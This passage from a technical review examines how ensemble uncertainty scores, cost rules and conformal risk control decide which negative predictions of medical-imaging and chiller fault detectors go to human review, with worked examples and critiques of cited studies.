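MEAN could beat VAR and still miss some anomalies that VAR finds. To see how much the two overlap, Tan and colleagues defined a hypothetical score, MEAN+VAR, which flags every negative that either score flags. It finds at least as many anomalies as MEAN but sends more cases to people. In the same retinal experiment, MEAN found most of the missed cases that VAR found. MEAN alone found 820 missed cases among its 2,285 flagged negatives, and MEAN+VAR found 877 among 2,569.

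The extra 284 readings added 57 missed cases. Extending the MEAN list by 284 would have added about 63, again by interpolation, so the union gained no more than reading further down the MEAN list would have. With test-time augmentation, the union did slightly better than a longer MEAN list would have in some settings, but the paper's counts of found and remaining misses for that method are inconsistent.

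A union is a crude combination, because it gives a top place on either list the same weight. The alternative is to learn how the signals should combine. In 2026 Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, proposed a learned rejection rule for medical images. It works in four steps:

1. An ensemble of three or five networks classifies each image, using a weighted average of the members' probabilities.
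2. The system computes two numbers from the result. One is the highest class probability in the average, which they call consensus confidence. The other, which they call ensemble disagreement, is the entropy of the average.
3. A small neural network takes these two numbers and estimates the probability that the ensemble is wrong. It learns this from held-out images on which the developers know whether the ensemble was right.
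4. Images above a cutoff go to a human expert. The developer states a target accuracy and a target rejection rate, and the system picks the cutoff that best balances them with calibration. The experiments aimed for 99 per cent accuracy on the accepted images and 5 per cent rejected.

The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve. This curve plots the error rate among accepted images against the share accepted, so a smaller area means the system rejects its mistakes earlier. Over twelve datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images, Nguyen Hong and colleagues report that the area was on average 68.2 per cent smaller than with a standard ensemble that rejects on confidence alone. With five members, the area fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043 on scans for bleeding inside the skull, and from 0.0058 to 0.0020 on CT scans for COVID-19. An ensemble of three with the learned rule also beat an ensemble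 of five without it on several datasets.

DEGRE does not use the members' disagreement as VAR measures it, so these results are weaker evidence for using both signals than they appear. Its second input is the ENTROPY score, which depends only on the average. Five outputs of 0.23 and the outputs of case B produce identical inputs, so the small network cannot distinguish them. The paper's abstract puts "variance" in brackets after "internal disagreement", but the formulas do not include variance.

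On a yes-or-no task, the two inputs carry the same information, because both depend only on how far ȳ is from 0.5. The area under the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order in which the system rejects cases. If the small network learned only that lower confidence means more errors, it would reject cases in the same order as a confidence cutoff on the same average, and the area would not change. On such tasks, the improvement must come from something else, such as the unequal weights on the members, an irregular relation between confidence and error, or chance.

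The result on the smallest dataset, a set of head CT scans, may well be due to chance. The area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five members. All the rejection rates are multiples of one thirtieth, and the accuracies fit the same pattern, which suggests a test set of 30 images. If so, DEGRE rejected two images and classified 26 of the other 28 correctly, while the standard ensemble rejected five and classified 23 of the other 25 correctly. One or two images could account for the difference.

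Nguyen Hong and colleagues tried to isolate the value of disagreement with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They added a disagreement term to confidence by a fixed rule, without the learned network. The area improved from 0.0334 to 0.0282 on the head CT scans but worsened from 0.0058 to 0.0081 on the COVID-19 scans. (The table gives the ensemble size as three, though the figures match the five-member results.) These mixed results leave open whether the spread of the members' outputs adds anything to their average.

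DEGRE also treats uncertain positive and negative predictions alike, as Chow's classifier did. A version for missed anomalies would train the small network only on negative predictions and give it VAR as a real second input. It would still need labelled examples of missed anomalies.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) combines the decision margin, which is how clearly one class leads, with the variance of the members' outputs through a signal-to-noise ratio. The same margin therefore indicates less confidence when the members disagree. Tan and colleagues had listed a similar score, one that combines the advantages of MEAN and VAR, as future work.

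The simplest way to combine the two parts would be to divide a case's distance from τ by the standard deviation of the outputs. With τ = 0.5, case B lies 0.27 below the threshold and has a standard deviation of 0.40, so it is only 0.67 standard deviations away and is worth reviewing. But case A, with all five outputs at 0.45, has a standard deviation of zero, so this ratio would place it infinitely far from the threshold and make it appear perfectly safe. Like VAR, the ratio would miss cases on which every member is equally unsure.

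### Separating data noise from model disagreement

There is also a more theoretical reason to keep the networks' disagreement separate from their average prediction. A blurred photograph may be as hard for a doctor to read as for a network. But if the networks disagree because they were trained on few similar eyes, a doctor who has seen many can settle the question. A score that measures only this kind of disagreement could send doctors the cases where their review helps most.

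The usual way to get such a score is to rearrange the earlier expression for KL as a split of the total entropy:

ENTROPY = average entropy of the members' outputs + KL.

As in the variance identity, the first part measures data noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and the KL part measures model disagreement (epistemic uncertainty). In case A the total is all data noise, while in case B model disagreement makes up 0.341 of the 0.539. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes this split as standard for choosing which examples to label next, deciding when a model should decline to answer, and spotting unfamiliar inputs.

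Recent work casts doubt on whether the parts measure what their names say. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites results from 2025 in which existing estimates of model uncertainty became little better than random once the data contained a substantial amount of noise. Early anomalies involve this kind of noise, because mild cases overlap with normal ones and the correct label is often ambiguous. The paper also objects that KL does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. VAR has the same defect if complete ignorance means outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, because an even spread has a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.25 when half of a large ensemble outputs 0 and the other half outputs 1.

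Disagreement can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the case. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites earlier findings that the epistemic part can fall as networks get larger, even when the training data are inadequate or the new data differ from them. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025), the members of an ensemble grew more alike as training went on. Using larger networks or training them longer may therefore lower VAR for all cases while the detector still lacks examples of mild faults.

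Gillis and colleagues also cite evidence that the additive split breaks down when the ensemble is finite or its predictions do not match reality. In the variance version, small ensembles underestimate the epistemic part. It equals VAR times (*K* − 1)/*K*, so with five members it is a fifth too small on average. This does not change the ranking, but it distorts the balance between the two parts.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the parts of the split measure what they are named for. An ensemble is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases for which it gives the same set of outputs, the true probabilities vary in the same way as the members' outputs. If the ensemble met this condition, four fifths of the cases with the same outputs as B would have a true anomaly probability of 5 per cent, and one fifth would have a probability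 of 95 per cent. The disagreement would then measure how much the true probabilities differ among those cases.

Even this condition, the most favourable one for the split, favours MEAN. A reviewer who read 100 cases like B would expect to find 23 anomalies, 4 among the 80 low-risk cases and 19 among the other 20. A reviewer who read 100 cases on which every member outputs 0.23 would also expect to find 23. If the average output is accurate for both sets of 100, the difference in spread does not affect how many missed anomalies a reviewer finds, so ranking cases by their average finds the most. This argument does not assume a Beta distribution or a fixed α + β.

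This argument assumes the averages are accurate, and for incipient anomalies they may not be. When the training data contain no mild faults, most members may place the boundary too far from the normal data, as in the empty-ring example. One member with a tighter boundary could then be right while the others pull the average down. Cases with an average of 0.23 and wide disagreement would then be anomalous more often than cases where every member outputs 0.23, so VAR would add information.

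A developer can check whether the variance helps find missed anomalies by comparing labelled negatives in the development data that have similar averages but different variances. If those with high variance contain more missed anomalies, a score that includes VAR should beat a lower threshold. Otherwise, the variance can be left out. This check requires some mild anomalies in the development data.

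## How many negatives to send for review

After ranking the negatives, a developer still has to decide how many to send for review. They can base the number on the time reviewers have, on the burden of reviews against the harm of misses, or on a limit on the share of anomalies that may go undetected. The first method needs only a good ranking, but the other two also need labelled cases that resemble those the system will handle in use.

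### A fixed budget

A time budget fixes the share of the negatives that people read. In the invented example of the opening section, they read 50 of 1,010 negatives and found 15 of the 30 missed anomalies. Two measures describe this result:

- false-negative precision = missed anomalies among the uncertain negatives ÷ all uncertain negatives = 15/50 = 30%
- false-negative recall = missed anomalies among the uncertain negatives ÷ all missed anomalies = 15/30 = 50%

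Even a perfect ranking could reach a precision of only 60 per cent here, because there are only 30 anomalies to find.

Jin and colleagues define the precision and mention the recall, but in place of recall they report how many missed anomalies remain after review. As they point out, that number alone rewards a method for sending more cases. A method that sends every negative to a person leaves no misses at all. Precision has the opposite weakness, as more invented figures for the same example show:

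| Negatives reviewed | Missed anomalies found | False-negative precision | False-negative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 3% |
| 50 | 15 | 30% | 50% |
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 80% |
| 1,010 | 30 | 3% | 100% |

Neither measure means much without the review load. For a given detector and review load, each measure is the number of anomalies found divided by a constant, so a ranking that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other.

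In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) compared methods for deciding which automated readings of retinal photographs need an eye specialist. They held the load equal in this way, with every method referring the same number of the 640 test images. They counted a decision as unsafe if the normal-or-abnormal result was wrong in either direction or if the system missed any disease. With a limit of 20 per cent, or 128 images, their learned score caught 119 of the 280 unsafe decisions, while referring the least confident predictions caught 88. The best possible score would have caught 128, so the learned score came close to the maximum, but more than half of the unsafe decisions were still not referred.

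To send a fixed share of negatives for review, the system has to rank each new batch by uncertainty. A fixed cutoff on the uncertainty score is simpler because the system can decide on each case as it arrives. Jin and colleagues set such a cutoff on the development data.

A fixed cutoff and a fixed share have different effects when the data change. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 negatives a week and its cutoff flags 50 of them. A new camera then takes slightly blurred pictures, which raises the uncertainty scores, and 120 negatives exceed the cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, the reviewers get all 120 cases and may fall behind. With a fixed share, they still get 50, and the other 70 keep their "normal" label even though the same scores would have sent them to review the week before. In the retinal study of Tan and colleagues, a cutoff meant to flag 5 per cent of negatives flagged more than 7 per cent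 of all images after this kind of change. A clinic that caps the load should still count the cases above the old cutoff, because a jump in that number is an early sign that the detector is receiving unfamiliar data.

### Weighing a review against a miss

Let *p* be the probability that a given negative is anomalous, *c* the cost of a review, *M* the cost of a miss, and *s* the probability that a reviewer recognises an anomaly. Without a review, the expected loss is *pM*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M*, since the reviewer may also miss the anomaly. A review is worth its cost when

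*p* > *c*/(*sM*).

With *c* = 10, *M* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.8, the cutoff is 10/8,000, or 1 in 800. Reviewing a case with a 1 in 500 chance of being anomalous costs 10 and saves 16 on average. At 1 in 1,000, it saves only 8. Sulman and colleagues use a simpler version of this rule, in which the loss from accepting a decision equals the probability that it is unsafe, and the loss from referring it is fixed. This is the same as setting *M* to 1 and assuming that the specialist never errs.

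Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly recall 5 per cent of healthy cases, and each recall costs 200, this adds about 10 to the cost of each review. The cutoff then rises to roughly 1 in 400.

*M* differs a lot between applications. A person with early retinopathy may not return for a year or more, whereas a chiller produces new data all day. A detector that misses a mild chiller fault on Monday can still catch it on Tuesday, so *M* for such a fault is often just the cost of the delay.

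A review budget implies a value for *M*, the cost of a miss, even if the manager who set the budget never considered it. Suppose reviewers stop after 50 cases, and the fiftieth has a 1 in 50 chance of being anomalous. With *c* = 10 and *s* = 0.8, stopping there makes sense only if a miss costs 625. If a miss actually costs 10,000, they should continue until the chance falls to 1 in 800. In the invented example, that means reviewing nearly all the negatives, because about 1 in 34 is anomalous, and a negative falls below 1 in 800 only if the detector can identify it as far safer than average.

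### Why the cost rule needs calibrated probabilities

The cost rule compares each score with a fixed number, so the scores must be calibrated, which means that among cases with a score of 1 in 800, about 1 in 800 should be anomalous.

A model's raw outputs can be far from the true probabilities. Developers often train on equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases, even if only 1 case in 200 is anomalous in use. An output of 0.10 then means odds of 1 to 9 in the training data, but 1 to 1,791 in use, because the odds of an anomaly are 199 times lower. Someone who read the 0.10 as a 10% chance would review a case whose probability is well below the cutoff for review. The equivalent cutoff on the raw output is about 0.20.

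Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, make this kind of correction by adding one constant to the log-odds of every output. They choose the constant so that the average corrected output equals the share of positive cases in a small labelled sample. In the example above, the constant would be about −5.3. This corrects only the overall rate. If the anomalies encountered in use are milder than those in training, they score lower, and no single constant can fix this.

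Other corrections may not help. When Sulman and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their retinal network, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies went from 0.123 to 0.126. That is about a hundred times the 1 in 800 cutoff, although the gap may be smaller among the most confident negatives.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of labelled data. If 1 in 800 negatives is actually an anomaly, a sample of 8,000 would contain 10 anomalies on average, give or take about 3, so the developer could hardly tell a rate of 1 in 600 from one of 1 in 1,100.

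VAR is a variance, not a probability, so to use it in the cost rule a developer has to fit a curve that converts it into an observed frequency of anomalies. A common choice is isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls. Fitting the curve also requires labelled negatives, including enough of the missed anomalies to fix its height.

### A limit on the miss rate

Conformal risk control does without probabilities and requires only a score and a set of labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss that never exceeds a known maximum *B* and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. From all the settings, they choose the least cautious one for which

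(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · R̂ + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂ is the average loss on the *n* calibration cases and α is the target.

To limit the false-negative rate of the whole scheme, a developer calibrates only on anomalies. An anomaly is missed if the detector calls it normal with uncertainty too low to trigger a review. The loss is 1 for a missed anomaly and 0 for any other. If *k* of the *n* anomalies are missed, the condition becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

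With 200 anomalies and a target of 5 per cent, at most 9 may go unflagged, since 9 gives 10/201, or 0.0498, and 10 gives 11/201, or 0.0547. The developer sorts the 200 anomalies by score and puts the cutoff just below the tenth-lowest score.

The extra 1 counts the next anomaly, which brings the list to 201. If the new anomaly comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. It goes unflagged only if it lands among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/201. This argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or whether they are calibrated. It does assume exchangeability, which means that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information.

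With fewer than 19 anomalies, even a cutoff that flags all of them fails the 5 per cent test, so the system has to send every case to a person.

The guarantee covers misses but doesn't limit the review load. Even a useless score can meet the 5 per cent target by flagging about 95 per cent of all cases. A developer who wants fewer reviews therefore needs a better score, and can account for the guarantee when training the model. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that, on images of tumours, such training lowered the false-positive rate by 23 to 42 per cent on average, depending on the target, while the limit on misses still held.

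The false-negative rate meets the requirement on the loss, because flagging more cases can never create a miss. The share of anomalies among the certain negatives does not, because it can rise as more cases are flagged. If 2 of 100 certain negatives are anomalous, flagging 20 healthy ones for review raises the share among the rest from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their basic rule can overshoot the target by almost any amount for losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these losses, provided that the chosen setting is stable when one case is removed from the data.

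### Average guarantees and high-confidence guarantees

The 5 per cent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 200 anomalies the developer might have collected. An operator has only one system, calibrated on one such set. The true miss rate varies between systems calibrated this way, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about 45 per cent of them miss more than 5 per cent of anomalies.

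Angelopoulos and colleagues' own experiment shows the same spread. They used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of each polyp's area that a network misses in images of the gut, with a target of 10 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large minority of the splits must have exceeded 10 per cent.

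People can easily mistake such an average for a guarantee about their own hospital or a single patient. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica (2024) suggests adding misreadings of conformal methods to the familiar lists of ways people misread p-values and confidence intervals.

A high-confidence guarantee applies to the specific system that the operator has. To be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below 5 per cent, the developer may leave at most 4 of the 200 anomalies unflagged, compared with 9 for the average guarantee. Stricter limits require more data. A system that misses 1 per cent of anomalies flags all of *n* anomalies with probability 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence therefore requires 299 anomalies with no misses, or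 473 with one miss. An average guarantee of 1 per cent requires only 99 anomalies with no misses.

If 1 case in 200 is anomalous, collecting 299 anomalies takes about 60,000 cases with true labels. People must also label the cases the detector called negative, or the anomalies it missed won't be counted.

### Conformal triage of head scans

In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) applied a high-confidence method to head CT scans. They used an existing network that was built to find bleeding inside the skull but also turned out to detect tumours and other serious abnormalities. They set two cutoffs on its output. The system labels scans above the upper cutoff high risk and scans below the lower cutoff low risk, and leaves the rest undecided.

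They set both cutoffs with a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. List the possible cutoffs from strict to loose.
2. For each one, count the errors in the group it creates and compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
3. Choose the loosest cutoff that meets the target together with every stricter one.

The targets are predictive values. A negative predictive value of 95 per cent means that 95 per cent of the scans in the low-risk group are normal. The positive predictive value is the percentage of scans in the high-risk group that are abnormal.

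The researchers had two sets of scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The larger held 9,122 consecutive exams, with labels that a program extracted from the radiologists' reports and a neuroradiologist then checked. The smaller held 827 exams that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had carefully labelled. They calibrated on 3,000 exams from the larger set and tested on the rest and on the smaller set. They compared their method with a rule that an expert had designed by hand, and they tried three ways of combining the network's outputs for a scan's slices into one score. The results below are for targets of 90 per cent positive and 95 per cent negative predictive value.

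| Method | Positive predictive value, routine labels | Negative predictive value, routine labels | Undecided, routine labels | Negative predictive value, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% | 87.3% |
| Logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% |
| Simple thresholding | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% | 94.2% |
| Hand-designed rule | 70% | 96% | 14% | 94% |

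Simple thresholding greatly improved the high-risk group compared with the hand-designed rule, but left a few more scans undecided. The paper's main result is a drop from 233 false positives with a single cutoff to 8, with 14 per cent of scans undecided. The paper attributes this result to logistic regression with the targets above, but its table gives 4.8 per cent undecided for that method.

The last column matters most for missed anomalies. Under expert labels, all three versions fell below the 95 per cent target, two of them by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to routine reports that had missed some abnormalities, so the calibration set included abnormal scans labelled "normal". Routine reports are most likely to miss early disease, and these errors carry over into any guarantee computed from the labels.

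A system with a high negative predictive value can also miss many positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and the system puts 800 in the low-risk group, 95 per cent of them correctly. The other 40 are abnormal, so the system meets its target but misses 40 per cent of the abnormal scans.

### When the calibration set lacks early cases

Exchangeability requires calibration cases like those the system will process in use. But collections of known anomalies tend to contain mostly severe cases, because people noticed those.

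Suppose that 190 of the 200 calibration anomalies are severe and 10 are mild. The rule allows 9 to go unflagged, and all 9 may be mild. The miss rate is then 4.5 per cent overall and 90 per cent for mild cases. If half of the anomalies that occur in use are mild, the system misses about 45 per cent of all anomalies, nine times its target.

The paper on conformal risk control offers a correction for known shifts, which gives more weight to cases that are more common in use than in calibration. Here each mild case would count 10 times and each severe case about half. But the largest possible loss *B* would also rise to 10, and 10/201 is almost the whole 5 per cent, so not even one severe case could go unflagged. The correction also requires the calibration set to contain some mild cases.

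A separate limit for mild anomalies is more direct. With 50 mild cases and a 5 per cent target, the cutoff can leave one unflagged, since (1 + 1)/(50 + 1) is 0.039. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a developer with several such limits can use the most cautious of the resulting cutoffs.

Li and colleagues audited a system that applies one limit to all patients with lung cancer, either releasing a patient without review or sending the case to a person. The system used ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label for, say, 90 per cent of all patients. If a fraction π of the patients are positive, that guarantee can be as weak as 1 − 0.1/π for the positive patients alone. In their data π was 22.8 per cent, so the guarantee for positive patients could be as weak as 56 per cent. Where fewer than 10 per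 cent of patients are positive, the bound falls to zero, so the system could release every positive patient and still meet the overall guarantee.

In the audit, correcting the scores for the new hospital population reduced reviews by releasing more patients, some of whom were positive. A separate threshold for positive patients stopped most of these releases, but it did so by sending nearly everyone back to review, because the calibration set held too few positive cases. With 8 or fewer positive cases, no patient can be released under a 90 per cent guarantee for positive patients. Li and colleagues also require separate patients for correcting the scores, setting the threshold and testing the result, which leaves even fewer positive cases for each step. An operator has to audit some unreviewed cases to learn which anomalies the calibration set lacks.

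### Rules that learn when to defer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally good at every case, with one value of *s*. In practice, a doctor may be much better than the detector on some images and worse on others. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, learns where the doctor does better.

CoDoC uses only the diagnostic model's output and does not change the model. It is trained on that output, the true diagnosis and a clinician's reading for each case. From these it estimates four distributions of the output, one for each combination of diseased or healthy and clinician right or wrong. For each possible output, it then computes how much sensitivity and specificity would gain if the clinician decided instead of the model. The developer chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and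 specificity, and CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the weighted gain is positive.

The range of outputs that CoDoC defers to a clinician can lie anywhere on the scale, including on both sides of the detection threshold. Outside that range, the model's prediction is used without human review, whether it is positive or negative. CoDoC therefore reduces the number of human readings, while the scheme of Tan and colleagues increases it.

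A simpler approach is to try many pairs of cutoffs and keep the pair with the best results. With few positive cases, many pairs tie, and the choice among them is arbitrary. CoDoC smooths the four distributions so that the gain changes gradually with the output and crosses zero at definite points. With large training sets, the two approaches gave nearly identical results. On a set of American mammograms with only 26 cancers for training, CoDoC did better.

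The largest test replayed British breast screening for 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7 and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the share of cancers found rose slightly, from 67.6 to 68.3 per cent. A second CoDoC setting found 71.0 per cent of the cancers, but specificity fell from 96.1 to 95.1 per cent. Compared with the usual process, that is about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms among these women. Dvijotham and colleagues call the lower specificity non-inferior because their test allows a drop of up to 5 points. All of these results come from past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

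Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial tuberculosis detectors by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but did not improve the two strongest. The researchers then tested whether any rule could have helped those two by allowing up to ten separate deferral ranges and training the rule on the test data. Even with that advantage, there was almost no improvement. A developer can run the same check before building a deferral system. The check covers only rules that use the detector's single output, so a rule that also uses disagreement within an ensemble might still help.

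RetinaGuard, the retinal system from the start of this section, uses a small model to estimate the probability that a decision is unsafe. The model's inputs are the network's confidence, the spread of 20 dropout passes and sometimes disagreement with a second network. The system runs the second network only if its output seems likely enough to change the decision to justify the computing time.

Sulman and colleagues measured how often each score ranks an unsafe decision above a safe one, where chance gives 50 per cent. Mutual information, which is the KL score over the dropout passes, did so 63 per cent of the time, the entropy of the calibrated output 70 per cent, and a learned combination of the uncertainty signals 75 per cent. These results agree with the earlier finding that averages work better than measures of disagreement, at least for dropout, and suggest that a learned combination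 can improve on both.

They then set the referral threshold using conformal risk control with a 5 per cent limit and 384 calibration images. With a weaker retinal network, RetinaGuard could accept 37.0 per cent of cases without review, compared with 10.3 per cent for a rule based on confidence alone. The 5 per cent limit applies to unsafe acceptances as a share of all cases, so up to 13.5 per cent of the cases RetinaGuard accepted could be unsafe.

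With a stronger retinal network, adding the second network gave no improvement over the uncertainty signals alone, and RetinaGuard's lead at equal review budgets shrank to a few percentage points. In both versions, the small model had learned from labelled examples of the detector's mistakes. A developer with no recorded early faults does not have such examples.

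## Evidence from chillers and other industrial equipment

Developers of machine fault detectors often have no records of early faults. Jin and colleagues measured how much this matters by withholding mild faults from a chiller detector in controlled amounts and counting how many it missed. Jin's dissertation describes the same experiments in more detail. The researchers simulated the review of uncertain negatives without technicians and counted every missed fault that was flagged for review as corrected.

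### The chiller experiment

The RP-1043 recordings from the 90-ton chiller contain a reading every ten seconds, and the researchers kept only readings from steady operation. Each reading has sixteen features, including the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the machine, the pressure and temperature of the refrigerant at several points, the compressor motor's power use and the two water flow rates. Two of the six faults are reductions in those flow rates, so the detector's inputs measure them almost directly. Other selections of features gave similar results.

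The researchers split about 125,000 readings into a development set and a test set, each containing all five severity levels. They then varied the incipient ratio ρ, the share of SL1 and SL2 readings kept in the development set, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At ρ = 0, the detector learned only from normal readings and severe faults.

They built bagged ensembles of small neural networks and of decision trees, which classify a reading through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about its features. For each type, they tried many settings, such as tree depth, and used the best ones for the ensemble members. They compared ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 25 members with a single model. The threshold τ was either 0.5 or the value that gave a false-positive rate *q* of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 per cent on the development data. The cutoff for review flagged 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the negatives in the same data.

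### How many mild faults the detectors missed

Except for some single decision trees, the detectors missed almost no severe faults. They missed far more mild faults, especially when the development data contained no mild faults. Raising *q* from 1 to 10 per cent reduced these misses in every setting.

Adding mild faults to the development data also helped a great deal, even at ρ = 0.2. That setting added more than 4,000 readings, which the researchers call a small amount. The chiller ran with six faults at two mild levels under 27 operating conditions, giving 324 combinations. If the researchers drew the readings at random, the detector probably learned from nearly all of those combinations. An operator who records one mild leak for an afternoon also gets over a thousand readings, but they cover only one fault under a narrow range of loads, and the experiment does not show how much they would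 help.

The test data may have been too easy for a similar reason. Readings ten seconds apart are nearly identical, so if neighbouring readings were divided between the training and test sets, many test readings were close copies of training readings. All the readings also came from one machine, and a detector trained on one chiller may do worse on another.

Ensembles of five models performed substantially better than a single model. Tree ensembles kept improving up to 25 members, while neural network ensembles gained little beyond five. Jin and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles have more room to improve because a single tree is a weaker classifier than a single network.

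A larger ensemble can detect fewer mild faults if the threshold stays at its default. In *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained detectors only on normal readings and SL4 faults. When they gave each reading the label with the highest average probability, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5, detection of SL1 faults declined as the ensembles grew.

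Suppose that 40 per cent of the members give a mild leak an output near 1, and the rest an output near 0. A member picked at random detects the leak 40 per cent of the time. The average of 64 members is always close to 0.4, so the ensemble never detects the leak with a threshold of 0.5 and always detects it with a threshold of 0.2.

When the researchers set the threshold from the false-positive rate instead, larger ensembles detected slightly more SL1 faults. For random forests, a kind of bagged tree ensemble, the advantage over the default rule grew to about 15 per cent on faults milder than SL4, with little effect on false alarms.

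They also found that weak members reduced the ensembles' detection of SL1 faults. In one ensemble of 64 trees and another of 64 networks, they selected the members with false-positive and false-negative rates below 2 per cent on the training data. Each of these members detected more SL1 faults on its own than its whole ensemble did. A developer who has no examples of mild faults can therefore still improve detection of them by removing the members that do badly on normal readings and severe faults.

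### Ranking the missed chiller faults

Among the readings that the detectors called normal, MEAN found more of the missed mild faults than VAR did, for both trees and networks. MEAN could have found more simply by flagging more readings, so the researchers also compared false-negative precision, which was higher for MEAN too. Flagging every reading that either score selected left barely fewer missed faults than using MEAN alone.

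These results agree with the theorem that favours MEAN, and they are a reason to avoid VAR for mild faults. However, MEAN still finds only what a lower threshold would find.

False-negative precision would also be much lower in a working building, because the test set contains about as many mild faults as normal readings, or more. Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of mild faults and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal readings. With 20,000 readings of each kind, it calls 25,000 of them normal, and 6,000 of those are missed faults. A reviewer picking negatives at random would find a missed fault 24 per cent of the time. If only 1 reading in 100 came from a mild fault, about 0.3 per cent of the same detector's negatives would be wrong, and a ranking would have to separate missed faults from correct negatives much better to produce a useful list.

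The earlier paper tested a score, MEAN-STD, that subtracts one standard deviation of the members' outputs from their average probability of "normal", so a reading looks less normal when the members disagree. The score changes the detector's own decision, and the paper has no review step. MEAN-STD barely changed how many faults the ensembles detected, but it helped them identify the correct fault. With 64 trees, the true fault was among the top two candidates for almost 60 per cent of the SL1 readings.

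### Training on normal readings alone

Severe faults can also be missing from the records. A one-class support vector machine can still be trained in that case because it uses only normal data. It learns a boundary around most of that data and treats everything outside as anomalous. On the chiller data, it missed more of both the mild and the severe faults than the supervised trees and networks did. Bagged ensembles of 5 and 25 models performed about as well as a single model. The researchers counted these models' misses but did not rank their negative predictions for review.

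One-class models also did poorly in the earlier paper, even though the researchers used SL4 faults to choose the best models. At a false-positive rate between 0.5 and 1 per cent, autoencoders and supervised models both detected around half of the SL1 faults, but the autoencoders detected far fewer of the SL2 to SL4 faults.

The wide range of normal readings may explain part of this. A chiller's readings change with its load and water temperature, so a boundary wide enough to include all normal readings can also include a fault that changes them less than a new load does. A classifier trained on a severe leak can learn the direction in which leaks shift the readings and detect smaller shifts in that direction. The researchers likewise conclude that severe faults are very helpful for detecting milder ones.

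### Using dropout to list possible faults

In their 2019 study of building faults, Jin and colleagues used disagreement to suggest which fault a chiller might have. They trained a network to distinguish seven states (normal operation and the six faults), using only SL4 examples of each fault. They then ran it 100 times on the same input, with a 10 per cent chance of dropping each hidden unit. A rate of 50 per cent had made the network unreliable even on familiar faults.

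A state went on the list of possible diagnoses if its average probability was above 20 per cent, or if its standard deviation was more than 10 per cent of the total for all states. For comparison, the researchers trained a network without dropout and listed every state with a probability above 20 per cent.

| Actual fault | Plain network, SL1 | Dropout network, SL1 | Plain network, SL2 | Dropout network, SL2 |
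|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low evaporator flow | normal | normal, evaporator flow, leak | normal, evaporator flow | evaporator flow, leak |
| Low condenser flow | fouling | normal, condenser flow, fouling | condenser flow, fouling | condenser flow, fouling |
| Refrigerant leak | normal | normal, leak, overcharge, fouling | normal | normal, leak |
| Refrigerant overcharge | normal | normal, overcharge | normal | normal, overcharge |
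| Condenser fouling | normal | normal, leak, overcharge, fouling | normal | normal, fouling |
| Non-condensable gas | overcharge | normal, overcharge, fouling, gas | overcharge | overcharge, gas |

The dropout network listed the true fault in all 12 cases, while the plain network listed it in only 2. In 7 cases the plain network listed only "normal", while the dropout network also listed at least one fault. The strongest evidence for using the variance comes from mild overcharge, where the average output showed high confidence in normal operation and only the variance pointed to overcharge.

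But the table covers only faulty chillers, and to judge the rule, an operator would also need to know how often it lists a fault for a healthy one. The researchers report that the outputs varied little on normal readings, but their rule compares each state's spread with the total spread, so even a tiny spread can put a fault on the list.

The rule produces a list for every reading, whatever the most likely state, so it does not single out negatives either. For a mild leak, a technician would have to consider three faults as well as the possibility that nothing is wrong. The researchers propose the lists as a guide for maintenance, but no technician used them in the study.

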